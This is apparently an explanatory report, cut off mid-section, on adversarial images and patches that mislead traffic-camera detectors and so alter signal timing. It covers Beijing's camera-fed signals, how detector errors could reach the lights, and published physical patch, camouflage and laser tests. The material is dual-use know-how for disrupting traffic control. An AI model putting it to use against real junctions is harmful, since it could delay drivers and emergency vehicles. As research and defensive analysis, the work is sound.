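# Adversarial Examples in Camera-Based Traffic Monitoring and Their Effects on Urban Traffic Control

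## How cameras set traffic lights, and how an image can mislead them

Camera-based traffic monitoring uses roadside cameras and image-recognition software to count vehicles, measure queues and, in a growing number of cities, set the timing of traffic lights. The software usually relies on a machine-learning model, a program that has learned from many example images what a car or a bus looks like. A person can deliberately alter an image so that the model gives a wrong output, sometimes through changes that nobody looking at the image would notice. Researchers have studied this weakness for more than a decade and call the altered input an adversarial example. At a junction, an adversarial example could cause a wrong vehicle count, which may lead to a badly timed green light and a queue that may block the next junction.

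Researchers study the subject in three settings. Some experiments alter stored images and measure how a model's output changes. Others feed false vehicle data into a traffic simulation and measure the delay. A few use real equipment on real streets. Results from one setting may not hold in another. A pattern that misleads a model on stored images may fail in rain or at dusk. Similarly, a false count that jams a simulated junction may cause little delay at a real one where the controller limits the length of every green light.

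### Beijing's camera-fed signals

Beijing deployed several systems of this kind in 2026. In the north-western district of Haidian, 19 junctions run on a platform that turns data from cameras and other roadside sensors into a live three-dimensional model of the traffic and uses it to time the lights. When a junction is congested, the system extends the green light by 1 to 15 seconds, according to a June report in Beijing Daily (北京日报), *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026). The eastern district of Chaoyang has 62 junctions under a different system, most of them along Chaoyang Road and in the Wangjing area. That system, supplied by Qianfang Technology (千方科技), combines roadside video with data from navigation apps and road-network data, according to Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026).

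Some of Beijing's "smart" signals do not depend on cameras. Since November the navigation company Amap (高德) has supplied the traffic police with timing advice for nearly 100 junctions. It draws on the movements of people who use its app and has installed no new cameras, as 北京日报's *北京近百个路口试用新型红绿灯，能看车流调时长* (2026) explains. An altered image would have no obvious way to affect that system, although false location data might. In the Tongzhou district, more than 400 junctions switched in May to timing from detectors on the signal poles, according to *北京のクラウド制御型信号機、最適な信号時間をスマートに算出* (2026) in the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online (人民網日本語版). Those detectors could be cameras, radars or both.

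The reported gains are large, and they come from city authorities, suppliers or monitoring by unnamed parties. For 13 of the Haidian junctions, in an area called Sidaokou, Beijing Daily reported that average speed rose by about 21% and the congestion index fell by about 19%, without naming who measured them. The same figures appeared four days later in 人民網日本語版's *北京の交差点19ヶ所にAI搭載の信号機投入 渋滞指数が約19％下降* (2026), which credits the business channel of the state broadcaster CCTV, so the two reports amount to one set of numbers. In Chaoyang, an average fall in delay of 15% or more at the main junctions was reported from "monitoring". The figure given at Amap's launch was a 19.4% reduction in time spent stationary. None of these comparisons includes similar junctions that kept their old timing, so other causes, such as a change in season or roadworks elsewhere, could account for part of the difference.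 The exact size of the gains matters less for the question of deception than the fact that roadside video in two districts now helps to determine how long drivers wait.

### From a frame to a green light

Cameras cover all 13 Sidaokou junctions in Beijing, and a large AI model adjusts the signals, according to *北京红绿灯用上AI大模型！试点区域通行体验明显改善* (2026), a report on Beijing Daily's news site, 京报网. Public accounts of the Beijing systems name the stages of the process but no particular vision model, though the general technique is well established.

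The software processes each frame as a grid of numbers. A high-definition image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains about 6.2 million numbers, each usually between 0 and 255.

A vision model counts the vehicles in a camera image. The model may be an object detector, which draws a box around each vehicle it finds, names the vehicle's type and gives the box a confidence score. The software drops every box whose score falls below a set threshold, so an attacker can remove a car from the count by changing the image enough to move the car's score from just above the threshold to just below it. Alternatively, the model may produce a density map, a grid of numbers whose sum is the estimated number of vehicles. A car that covers four cells might contribute 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to one. Density maps suit crowded scenes in which vehicles hide one another,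 but they give a total without identifying individual cars.

A single frame shows where cars are but not how they are moving, so tracking software links each box to a box in the next frame, typically by comparing overlap, appearance and expected motion. This lets a car keep one identity as it crosses the picture. Haidian's platform also joins the tracks from several cameras into one continuous path. Police use these paths for enforcement when poor light, distance or an obstruction keeps one camera from capturing a number plate, because they can find another camera's view of the same car. Tracking also smooths over brief errors. A car that drops out of a single frame usually keeps its track, so an attacker would have to hide it across many frames to keep it out of the count.

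The software estimates the queue from the tracks. It maps positions in the image onto lanes, finds the vehicles that are stopped or moving slowly, and either counts them or measures the distance from the stop line to the last one. A density map gives a cruder estimate, the number of vehicles on an approach (a road leading into the junction).

The estimates then go to the controller, which switches the lights, or to a computer that sends it timing plans. A controller works in phases, which are sets of movements that get a green light at the same time, such as northbound and southbound traffic going straight on. In Haidian, the model analyses flow, queue length and congestion, and can generate about 200 timing plans within 50 seconds. Qianfang's software in Chaoyang has five programs, for coordination, diagnosis, optimisation, control and evaluation. The diagnostic program scans for more than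 30 kinds of event, such as queues that spill back into the previous junction. The system also releases traffic from upstream junctions in batches, based on the number of vehicles left over at the end of a green.

A false vehicle count could change how long each direction gets a green light. 人民網日本語版 illustrates Amap's approach with a signal cycle of 100 seconds. If the ratio of east–west to north–south traffic is 5 to 5, each direction gets 50 seconds of green; if it is 8 to 2, they get 80 and 20 seconds. The example leaves out the yellow and red intervals between greens. If the same rule used counts from a camera, and 20 vehicles were waiting in one lane in each direction but the camera missed 15 of those on the north–south road, the counts would be 20 and 5. The ratio would then be 8 to 2, and north–south traffic would get 20 seconds of green instead of 50.

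The US Federal Highway Administration's archived *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* gives a rule of thumb that clearing a queue takes 3 seconds of green plus 2 seconds for each vehicle in the lane. Twenty vehicles would therefore need 43 seconds. A 20-second green would clear only eight, leaving twelve to wait for the next cycle with any vehicles that had arrived in the meantime. These figures are calculated rather than observed, since the Beijing reports describe ordinary operation and none of them mentions an attack.

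Chaoyang's mix of inputs could reduce such an error. If navigation data show a long line of stationary phones on an approach where the camera registers five vehicles, the system could detect the disagreement. It is not public whether Qianfang's software makes that comparison or only blends the inputs into one estimate.

### Fixed-time, actuated and adaptive control

The effect of a false count depends heavily on how the junction uses its counts, and some junctions use none. Under fixed-time control, the greens, yellows and reds have preset lengths and follow a preset order. FHWA recommends this for closely spaced junctions with steady traffic, such as those in city centres. One advantage it lists is that fixed-time control needs no vehicle sensors (devices that report vehicles to a signal, such as cameras, wire loops in the road or radars), so sensor failures cannot affect it. For the same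 reason, an adversarial example cannot change the signal timing at such a junction. The disadvantage is that the timing cannot adjust to an unplanned change in traffic.

Actuated control uses vehicle sensors to start and extend each green. A car that arrives at a red light triggers a "call" for its phase. Once the phase turns green, each further vehicle keeps it green a little longer. The phase ends when no vehicle has arrived for a set number of seconds (a "gap out") or when it reaches its maximum length (a "max out"). Many junctions apply this to the side roads only and keep the main road green until a vehicle on a side road triggers a call. In either version, a single missed or falsely detected vehicle can change the signal timing, because the controller responds to vehicles one at a time.

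Adaptive signal control continuously adjusts signal timing to measured traffic. The glossary in National Academies Press' *Signal Timing Manual*, the second edition of the FHWA handbook, defines an adaptive system as one that does not run on stored plans for particular hours of the day. Some adaptive controllers calculate their timing from explicit formulas. Others have learned it by trial and error, and researchers have tested learned controllers against false queues in simulation.

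Systems that adjust signals "continuously" do so at very different intervals. An Amap engineer told 人民網日本語版 that the company's system revises the timing about every 15 minutes outside rush hour and more often when traffic changes quickly. Qianfang's software completes an inspection round every 15 to 20 minutes. A two-second false reading could trigger a call at an actuated junction, but it would probably be lost in a 15-minute average. A false reading that lasts the full 15 minutes could affect every cycle until the next revision. An attacker must therefore sustain a false reading for longer to affect a slow system, but the system may also take longer to recover.

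### Green-time limits and conflict monitors

Between the estimate of traffic and the lamp stand limits that engineers set in advance. The minimum green is the shortest green a phase may receive, and it exists mainly because drivers need time to react and expect a green to last. The maximum green is the longest a phase may keep its green while somebody else is waiting. FHWA gives these typical values, in seconds:

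| Movement and road | Minimum green | Maximum green |
|---|---|---|
| Straight on, major arterial, limit above 40 mph | 10 to 15 | 50 to 70 |
| Straight on, major arterial, limit 40 mph or less | 7 to 15 | 40 to 60 |
| Straight on, minor arterial | 4 to 10 | 30 to 50 |
| Straight on, collector or local road | 2 to 10 | 20 to 40 |
| Left turn | 2 to 5 | 15 to 30 |

The maximum green already limits the effect of a broken vehicle sensor. Such a sensor normally reports a vehicle all the time, so the phase runs to its maximum in every cycle, but the light cannot stay green indefinitely. An adversarial example that made the camera system detect a permanent queue would have much the same effect. On a minor arterial, for example, it might waste 50 seconds of green on an empty road in every cycle, which is a good deal of time, but the maximum green would prevent it from wasting more.

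The limit on green time can fail in two ways under the ordinary rules of actuated control. First, many controllers raise the maximum green, up to a second threshold, after a phase has reached it several times in a row. Engineers added this feature to handle real surges in traffic, but a persistent false queue would also trigger it. Second, the clock for the maximum green starts only when a conflicting phase has a call. If the camera misses every car on the side road, the clock does not start, and the main road could keep its green while drivers on the side road wait. Engineers can prevent this with a setting called "recall", which gives a phase its turn in every cycle whether or not a sensor has detected anyone. The hidden drivers would then get at least the minimum green.

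Haidian's range of 1 to 15 seconds also limits the effect of a misleading image, if the software enforces the range strictly and makes no other changes to the timing. A falsely detected queue could then take at most 15 seconds per cycle from other traffic, and a real queue that the camera missed would still get the ordinary green, without the extension.

A separate hardware device, the conflict monitor, puts a junction into a safe state if conflicting greens appear, such as green for northbound and eastbound traffic at once. It has several names, including "malfunction management unit" (WSDOT, 2024). The monitor compares the signals going out to each direction and, if they conflict, overrides the controller and sets the lights flashing. The details vary from place to place. *Process Signal Control Conflict Monitoring*, from the traffic-technology company Iteris, describes flashing yellow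 on all sides, whereas *Flashing Operation*, from the Texas transport department (TxDOT), calls for flashing red on all sides. The lights keep flashing until a technician repairs the junction, according to Jefferson County's *Is it possible for two conflicting directions of traffic*.

The conflict monitor checks only the lights and has no connection to the traffic. It would not react if an empty road had green for a minute while forty cars waited at red, because one direction has green and the other has red. As long as the monitor works, a misled camera should therefore not be able to make the timing software give green to crossing directions at the same time. The harm to expect is badly timed greens, and the resulting delays can have consequences of their own, for example when an ambulance is stuck in the queue.

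Operators might not recognise badly timed green lights as an attack. *“AI交警”上岗，提升通行效率也是治堵良策* (2026), a commentary on the Chaoyang system in the newspaper Beijing News (新京报), warned that the signals depend heavily on sensors and network links, and called for plans to return to manual control after equipment failure, extreme weather or a network outage. The advice is sound for those cases, where a feed goes dark or produces obvious nonsense. An adversarial example would leave the feed running and the count plausible, so staff might see no reason to take over.

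### What makes an image adversarial

Cameras make mistakes without anyone's help. Glare, fog and a lorry parked in front of the lens all spoil counts. An adversarial example differs from these in that somebody has chosen the change for its effect on the model, and the standard definition expresses the choice as a problem of optimisation. Write the camera frame as a long list of numbers, x, and the changes as a list of the same length, d. The altered frame is

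x′ = x + d, where |dᵢ| ≤ ε for every position i.

The symbol ε (epsilon) is the perturbation limit, the largest change allowed to any single value of the input. Within that limit, the attacker looks for the d that maximises the model's error:

maximise L(f(x + d), y),

where f is the model, y is the correct answer and L measures how far the model's output lies from it. The values in x′ must also remain valid pixel values. For an object detector, L might grow with each missed vehicle. For a density map, such as that of a density estimator for the Indian city of Jaipur, it might be the difference between the estimated and the true number of vehicles. An attacker can also aim for one particular wrong answer, e.g., an empty road, and will then minimise the distance to that answer. On a scale of 0 to 255, a limit of 8 allows each value to move by about 3% of the range, which most people would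 find hard to see in a busy street scene.

A simplified model shows the main reason such small changes matter. Suppose the score for "car" is a weighted sum of all the values in the image, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. Raising each value by ε where its weight is positive and lowering it by ε where its weight is negative increases the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Each contribution is tiny, but they all raise the score, so the total grows in proportion to n, the number of values. Random noise of the same strength raises the score in some places and lowers it in others, so most of it cancels out. If the weights are of similar size, the noise's typical effect grows only with the square root of n. For a frame of 6.2 million values, the deliberate change would have about 2,500 times the effect of the noise. Real vision models are far from simple sums and usually shrink the frame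 before processing it, so this figure doesn't predict how they will respond. But for small changes, they often behave enough like a weighted sum for the argument to hold. It also explains why a camera can cope well with rain and grain but fail under a change that looks much milder.

The limit ε applies to only one family of attacks. An adversarial patch is a visible printed pattern designed to make a vision model err. The attacker can change the pixel values by any amount, but only inside a small region of the image. People can still overlook the patch, since a bright pattern on the side of a van looks like advertising.

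### What an attacker knows, and where an attacker can interfere

To find a good d, an attacker needs to know how the output responds to changes in the input. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's inner workings and can calculate that response directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access. The attacker can either submit many inputs and observe the outputs, which outsiders can rarely do with a roadside system, or build the attack on a different model and hope that it also works on the target. Researchers call this success transfer, and it tends to be less reliable than a white-box attack. White-box results thus show how badly a model can fail, while black-box results come closer to what an outsider could achieve. The distinction is less sharp in practice because many commercial products build on published models, and an attacker who guesses the right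 one may know most of what a white-box attack requires.

Knowing the model is of little use to an attacker who cannot change its input. An attacker could change the input in the video stream, at the lens or image sensor, or in the scene itself. These methods differ in the access they require and in what people would be able to see.

The mathematical definition fits the video stream best. Somebody who controls the connection between the camera and the analysis software can set each value in the frame individually and keep every change within ε. Nothing changes on the street, and an operator watching the altered video may not notice any difference either. Later compression and resizing may weaken the effect. The attacker must also break into the system first, and somebody with that much access might have simpler options, such as replaying old footage or interfering with the controller directly.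 Mirjalili (2026), in *AI-powered traffic lights are coming to an intersection near you*, recalls that American researchers examined a network of 100 traffic lights and, in attacks at real intersections, showed that an intruder could freeze the lights or change their timing. This shows that outsiders can get into signal networks, but the attacks did not involve misleading a camera.

An attacker can interfere at the lens or image sensor by changing the light that enters the camera, for instance with a translucent film or a beam of light. The attacker must be near the camera but needs no password. The attacker loses fine control over the image, because a mark on the lens blurs over a wide area and stays in the same part of the picture while the vehicles move. Passers-by would hardly notice a small mark on a lens several metres above the road, but an operator might well see a smudge or tint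 in the video. Many image sensors respond to near-infrared light, which people cannot see, but the filters in ordinary daytime cameras block most of it.

Interfering with the scene requires the least access, since anyone may drive or park on a public road, but it also has to work under the hardest conditions. An object in the street must mislead the model from changing distances and angles, in sun and shade, after the camera has blurred and compressed its image. Changes of a few percent in brightness rarely survive this, so these attackers generally use bold patterns that people can see but may have no reason to suspect.

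## Printed patterns that make a detector take a car for a bus

*Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch* (Shapira, Bitton and colleagues, 2022) presents an adversarial patch for the bonnet of a car. When the attack succeeds, the detector still draws a box around the car but labels it a bus, whereas many other attacks try to hide an object, such as a pedestrian or a stop sign. The researchers, at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, chose smart traffic lights as their setting.

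### Why a false bus matters

Relabelling a car as a bus does not change the number of vehicles on an approach, so it should make little difference at a junction that only counts them. It matters where the signals give buses priority. There, a controller may hold a green light for a few extra seconds to let an approaching bus through, or end a red light early for a waiting bus. A full bus can carry fifty people, which may justify some delay to drivers on the side road. For ambulances and fire engines, the controller often goes further, cutting short the current phase and moving to the one that the vehicle needs.

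A false bus could get the same extra seconds. Suppose a junction has a 90-second cycle, each detected bus shifts 10 seconds of green from the side road to the main road, and a false bus appears in every cycle. Over the 40 cycles in an hour, the side road would lose 400 seconds of green, or nearly seven minutes. A patched car that passed once would spare its driver one red light at most. To cause lasting congestion, an attacker would need many patched cars, or perhaps one parked within the camera's view. Minimum green times would preserve the side road's turn, and some controllers block new priority requests until a set time has passed, but the conflict monitor would not react.

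Whether a patch could obtain priority depends on how the junction recognises a bus. Many cities detect buses by an onboard radio transmitter or by satellite positioning, and a printed pattern would affect neither. Shapira and colleagues assume a camera system whose detector identifies buses and emergency vehicles, but they name no city that grants priority this way. They tested "bus" and "truck" as false labels, but no emergency vehicle label.

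### One pattern for many cars

The researchers mainly attacked YOLO, a family of fast object detectors. For each frame, a YOLO model first proposes many overlapping boxes. It estimates how likely each box is to contain an object, and how likely that object is to be a car, a bus and so on. The software multiplies these estimates to get the confidence score. It drops the low-scoring boxes, then removes duplicates by keeping only the highest-scoring box where several with the same label overlap heavily.

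To hide a car, an attacker only has to push the scores below the threshold. Relabelling is harder, because the box has to survive while its label changes. Shapira and colleagues expressed this aim as two penalties. If s_car and s_bus are the model's scores for "car" and "bus", each between 0 and 1, then

car penalty = −log(1 − s_car)

bus penalty = −log(s_bus)

The car penalty is large when the model's score for "car" is high, and the bus penalty is large when its score for "bus" is low. For an ordinary car with a car score of 0.90 and a bus score of 0.05, the penalties are about 2.3 and 3.0 (using natural logarithms). If a pattern changed the scores to 0.20 and 0.70, the penalties would fall to about 0.2 and 0.4.

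In simplified form, the computer then searches for the pattern p that minimises

average over many cars and views of [w × car penalty + (1 − w) × bus penalty] + k × roughness(p),

where w and k set the relative importance of the terms. Roughness measures abrupt colour changes between neighbouring points, which printers and cameras reproduce badly. At each step, the computer calculates how a small change to every colour in the pattern would affect the total, adjusts the pattern accordingly and starts again. The detector itself stays the same throughout. This calculation needs white-box access to at least one model, though not necessarily to the model that the city uses.

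Because the computer minimises an average, one pattern can work on many cars. A colour change that helps on a red hatchback seen from the left but fails on most other cars does not lower the average. Road-camera video suits this method because a single frame often shows several cars at different distances and angles. The researchers digitally placed the pattern on every suitable car, adjusting its size and position to match where the bonnet would appear. They also varied its brightness and contrast at random and added noise, so that the pattern would still work when printed and seen in different light.

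If the car score fell too quickly during the optimisation, the box could disappear or take a third label before the bus score had risen, so the researchers gave more weight to raising the bus score. The detector could also report the same vehicle twice, once as a car and once as a bus, because its step for removing duplicates compares only boxes with the same label. The researchers therefore tracked every box that overlapped the car's original position, whatever its label. When they tracked only the boxes still labelled "car", the share of relabelled cars fell from 94.6% to 55.3% and double detections rose from 12.2% to 42.6%.

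### Results on video and on toy cars

Shapira and colleagues used stored road-camera video from the internet. They optimised the pattern on 1,500 frames of an eight-minute clip and tested it on another 500 frames of the same clip. YOLOv5s, a small detection model, had found 1,084 cars in those 500 frames. When the researchers digitally added the pattern to the cars' bonnets, the model labelled 94.6% of the cars as buses. With a pattern of random colours, it labelled 4.2% as buses, so covering the bonnet explains little of the effect.

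The 1,084 detections include repeat detections of the same car, because one car can appear in many frames. Some cars may also have appeared in both the training and test frames. This overlap is less of a concern because the pattern also worked on footage from other cameras. It relabelled 89.8% of the cars in a second clip and 93.5% in a third, against 13.3% and 6.9% for random colours. A separate pattern made the detector label 88.9% of the cars as trucks.

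The patterns worked much less reliably on other models. The table gives the percentage of cars that each detector relabelled as buses in the first clip. Faster R-CNN is an object detector with a different design from the YOLO family.

| Pattern optimised on | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | YOLOv5s | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random colours) | 3.1 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| YOLOv3 | 90.5 | 42.5 | 40.3 | 40.3 |
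| YOLOv4 | 23.1 | 88.0 | 19.7 | 17.9 |
| YOLOv5s | 9.7 | 10.4 | 94.6 | 47.8 |
| All three YOLO models | 77.8 | 87.6 | 86.3 | 56.9 |

The YOLOv5s pattern relabelled between 9.7% and 47.8% of cars on the other three detectors. Optimising one pattern on all three YOLO models raised the success rate to 77.8% on YOLOv3 and 87.6% on YOLOv4, but lowered it modestly on YOLOv5s. Shapira and colleagues conclude that an attacker need not know the exact model. Their results support this if the city uses one of the models on which the pattern was optimised. Faster R-CNN was not one of those models, so it better indicates how the pattern would perform on an unknown system, and its rate rose only from 47.8% to 56.9%.

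The researchers report optimising another pattern on YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, yet it relabelled 85.6% of cars on YOLOv5s and only 29.7% on YOLOv3. Those rates would make more sense if the pattern had been optimised on YOLOv4 and YOLOv5s, so the reported list may contain a mistake. If it does, the 29.7% is another example of a pattern transferring poorly to a model it was not optimised on.

The low transfer rates may understate the patterns' effect, because a signal that responds to any bus in the image might still grant priority after a double detection. On YOLOv4, the YOLOv5s pattern fully relabelled only 10.4% of cars but caused double detections at a rate of 43.0%, while random colours caused none. On YOLOv3, however, random colours caused more double detections than the YOLOv5s pattern did (40.6% against 31.2%), so the pattern's double detections on that model cannot be credited to the optimisation.

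For the physical test, the researchers printed the pattern on paper, put it on the bonnets of two remote-controlled toy cars and filmed each one driving towards the camera. The success rate was 95.9%, against 3.7% for a random print. The researchers think this was slightly higher than in the digital test because a real patch always sits exactly where it should. The pattern also worked on the door (94.2%) and the boot (83%), although double detections rose. A print squeezed into a narrow shape worked 72.6% of the time.

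Each clip of a toy car lasted three to four seconds, or about 80 frames. At a rate of 95.9%, the detector would report a bus in about 77 of them. Tracking software that gives each vehicle its most frequent label would almost certainly label the car a bus. At a rate of 9.7%, the same software would rarely mislabel a car as a bus unless the errors were concentrated on a few cars. A system that reacts to a single frame would be easier to fool, but it would also react to many ordinary detection errors.

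Shapira and colleagues link to a short video of the attack on a real car, but they give no success rates for full-size vehicles. They did not connect the detector to a real or simulated signal controller, so the experiment tests only whether the detector mislabels the car. They also do not report how the toy-car results varied with distance, weather or time of day.

### Overhead patches that failed in every frame

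A field experiment published in the same year had a very different outcome. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of printed patches in the Californian desert. The researchers, most of them at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, fixed patches to a Jeep, including one about 1.2 metres square on its roof, and laid others on the ground along its route. A drone filmed the Jeep, mostly from about 120 metres up. The patches were meant to make Faster R-CNN detect objects that did not exist and overlook real vehicles nearby, rather than change a vehicle's label.

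The patterns worked well on stored images. On one set of drone images, the larger pattern reduced the detector's average precision from 0.71 to 0.02, while random colours left it at 0.71. (Average precision is a score from 0 to 1 that rises when a detector finds more objects and falls when it makes false detections.) In 22 video sequences filmed outdoors, however, the team found no frame in which a printed patch had worked as intended.

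The printed patterns appear to have failed in the field because of their size. Printing had not destroyed them, since close-up phone photographs of the prints did produce false detections. The desert scenery was not the cause either, since patterns pasted digitally into the desert images also worked. But in one digital test, shrinking the pattern or the background to 89.5% of its original size eliminated the effect, and the size difference in the field was far greater. One pattern was 160 pixels wide and was optimised on satellite images that showed 30 centimetres of ground per pixel, so it corresponded to a square 48 metres across. The printed version was about 40 times smaller.

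Hartnett and colleagues used one attack method and lightly trained detectors, which weakens the result as evidence against overhead patches in general. They optimised all but one patch without the random changes of size, angle and brightness normally used to help a pattern work in the real world. The exception, optimised with random resizing, also failed. They say other methods might succeed.

An earlier test had partly succeeded on full-size cars. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) put patches on or around three cars and filmed them from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. The detector's confidence that a box in the image contained an object fell by between 25% and 80%, depending on the car, the light and the placement. For cars in motion, it fell by 66% and 71%. The paper's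 text gives the largest reduction as 85%, but its results table does not support that figure.

Du and colleagues had two advantages over the desert team. They optimised each patch on images from the place where they later tested it, and they did so at roughly the right size. Both teams had white-box access to the detectors they attacked, which for Du and colleagues was a version of YOLOv3. Du and colleagues aimed to hide cars, which is easier than relabelling them, but lowering a detector's confidence does not always hide a car. If a detector gives a car a confidence of 0.95 and keeps every box above 0.5, a 25% reduction leaves the car visible, while an 80% reduction removes it.

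*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports exactly the same physical results as Du and colleagues, and its table cites their paper. Only its digital results are new, so the two papers together provide one physical experiment.

### Why distance, resolution, light and angle weaken a pattern

A patch can only influence a detector through the pixels that it occupies, and distance reduces their number. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, describe the loss with a simple ratio:

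pattern cells per image pixel = R × g / s,

where R is the number of coloured cells across the pattern, g is the width of the scene that one pixel covers and s is the width of the printed patch. In their main example, a two-metre patch has 256 cells across and each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres. The ratio is then about 7, so the camera blends roughly seven cells in each direction into a single pixel. Any effect that depended on differences between those cells is lost.

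The same reasoning applies to a roadside camera. Suppose a frame 1,920 pixels wide covers a 30-metre strip of road at the distance of the car. A patch 1.2 metres wide would be about 77 pixels wide in the frame. At four times the distance, it would be about 19 pixels wide, or about six if the software first shrinks the frame to a width of 640 pixels.

A higher-resolution camera does not necessarily help the attacker. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that patches optimised on images about 600 pixels wide often fail on images of 1,200 pixels or more, where a pedestrian fills a smaller part of the frame and the patch therefore has less influence over the detection. Like the resizing test in the desert study, this result points to a mismatch in scale between training and use.

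Viewing angle also distorts the pattern. From a camera 8 metres above the road, the line of sight meets a flat bonnet 60 metres away at only about 8 degrees, so one metre of bonnet looks about 13 centimetres tall. At 15 metres, the same length looks about 47 centimetres tall. A patch on a door or the back of a van would be distorted less, but it would face the camera for only part of the journey.

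Shrestha and colleagues measured both effects in simulation, with patches on the upper surfaces of vehicles. They attacked a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. With the camera almost directly overhead, the success rate fell from 69.1% at heights of 19 to 30 metres to 3.6% at 50 to 63 metres. Across all heights, it fell from 28.9% when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. The camera in the example above views a car 15 metres away at an angle of about 62 degrees from vertical. However, they had optimised their patches for views from nearly straight above, so a patch designed for roadside cameras could do better at that angle.

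An unusual camera angle can also impair a detector without any patch. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports simulations in which an unaltered car had a detection score of 97.6 at road level and 45.3 from a camera angled 60 degrees above the horizontal. A car with an older camouflage pattern also scored 45.3 at the steeper angle. Without the unaltered car for comparison, readers might have attributed the whole drop to the camouflage.

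A printer can produce only some of the colours that a screen can, and glare, shadow or dusk changes them again before they reach the camera. The desert team had to contend with strong sun, reflections and clouds of dust. An attacker can prepare for such variation by optimising a pattern over many conditions at once, but the pattern is then less well suited to each one. Shrestha and colleagues optimised a separate printable pattern for each of 24 simulated images, and every pattern succeeded on its own image. A single printable pattern intended for all vehicles, heights and positions succeeded on only 41.7% of the same images.

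### What physical tests achieved in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently tried to overcome these limits by covering the whole vehicle and modelling light more accurately. *R-PGA* (2026) tested camouflage stickers on a 1:24 model of an Audi in about 1,200 photographs. The average precision of YOLOv3 fell from 0.91 to 0.28. The attack was strongest in normal light, where average precision fell to 0.18, and weaker in strong light (0.30) and low light (0.36). The camera stood 20 to 50 centimetres from the model, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres from a real car. Many vehicles in a traffic camera's view are farther away.

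The same camouflage had far less effect on larger, more capable detectors than on YOLOv3, which dates from 2018. In digital tests, it cut YOLOv3's average precision from 0.53 to 0.02, but DINO's only from 0.90 to 0.74 and GLIP's from 0.94 to 0.67. The researchers had optimised the pattern on YOLOv3, so the smaller drops may reflect both greater robustness in the larger models and the difficulty of transferring the attack to them.

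Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, optimised one full-body pattern on four detectors with deliberately different designs, including recent transformer-based ones. In simulation, the attack succeeded in 77% to 82% of cases, depending on the group of detectors. They also report that the pattern outperformed earlier ones on a scaled-down model. The simulated rates are stronger evidence of transfer between detectors than the 2022 bus patch provided. But Liu and colleagues count an attack as successful when the detector's confidence drops below 50%. Shapira and colleagues used a threshold of 25%, at which some of the attacks counted as successful would still leave the vehicle detected as a car.

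Shrestha and colleagues obtained the weakest physical result. They printed a patch, applied it to two die-cast vehicles and photographed each vehicle with and without it. None of 21 attempts succeeded within the range of heights they had simulated. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 13.3% (at 95% confidence), which is above the 12.1% found in simulation, so the test does not show that printing made the patch less effective. One further attempt succeeded at a closer range, which fits the decline in success with height seen in simulation. Their patches also had little effect on four object detectors in simulation, including YOLOv8n, a small model from 2023. The largest gain over a non-optimised patch of the same size was 2.6 percentage points.

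Such comparisons matter because any object on a roof hides part of the car. Shrestha and colleagues attribute between half and nine-tenths of their raw success rates on object detectors to the mere presence of a patch. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, an optimised roof patch reduced average precision from 56% to 6%, but random colours alone reduced it to 20%, so almost three-quarters of the drop came from simply covering the roof.

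Average precision can also exaggerate an attack's effect. Cao and colleagues point out that it falls when a detector draws several boxes around one person, or a box around only the upper body, although a self-driving car would brake in either case. They count an attack as successful only if no box touches the person. Traffic monitoring needs a different measure, because two boxes around one car might add a vehicle to the count. In the digital part of the desert study, the pattern added false vehicles but hid very few real ones, so average precision on drone images fell to 0.02, while recall, the share of vehicles that the detector found, fell only from 0.77 to 0.73.

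Some physical tests are hard to assess because they are reported without failure rates. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) optimised a patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together. On stored images, the patch reduced the average precision of SSD, a detector not used in the optimisation, to 32%, compared with 57% for a plain grey patch. They show photographs of the printed patch in outdoor scenes but do not say how many attempts failed.

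These newer tests mainly measured whether a detector still found the vehicle. They did not measure how often it reported a bus, so they cannot confirm or refute the 95.9% from the toy cars. Whole-body camouflage would also be much easier to notice on the road than a sheet of paper on a bonnet, and software that searches images for patches might detect either.

### Lasers, flickering LEDs and projectors

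An attacker can also create a false pattern with light. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), researchers projected camouflage onto 3D-printed cars 18 centimetres long. The detector missed the car in every test image, but there were only a few images, all taken in a nearly dark room. Daylight would wash out most projections, so the result applies at best to poorly lit streets at night.

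Many image sensors record a frame line by line, so a laser or LED that flickers very quickly can brighten some lines and leave others dark. People see a steady light, but the camera records coloured stripes that may mislead a vision model. Researchers have tested this interference on vehicle cameras, which have to recognise traffic lights and road signs.

Printed patches can also target the cameras on automated vehicles. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) placed patches under two real traffic lights, a mobile one of the kind used at construction sites and a permanent one in a test area in the German state of Baden-Württemberg. In this attack, the signal works normally but an automated vehicle misreads it.

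Results from vehicle cameras may not apply to a camera on a pole. A roadside camera stays still, which makes it easier to keep a beam on target. But it hangs higher and is often farther from the attacker, and an operator watching the video could notice the stripes. At night, a longer exposure may blur the stripes, because each sensor line then collects light over several flickers.

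## Small pixel changes and false vehicle counts

An attacker who can alter the digital image may be able to raise or lower the vehicle count without a printed pattern, by changing every pixel too slightly for anyone watching the video to notice. Density maps are a natural target because the count is the sum of the map's values, so many small errors in the same direction add up.

### A density estimator for a junction in Jaipur

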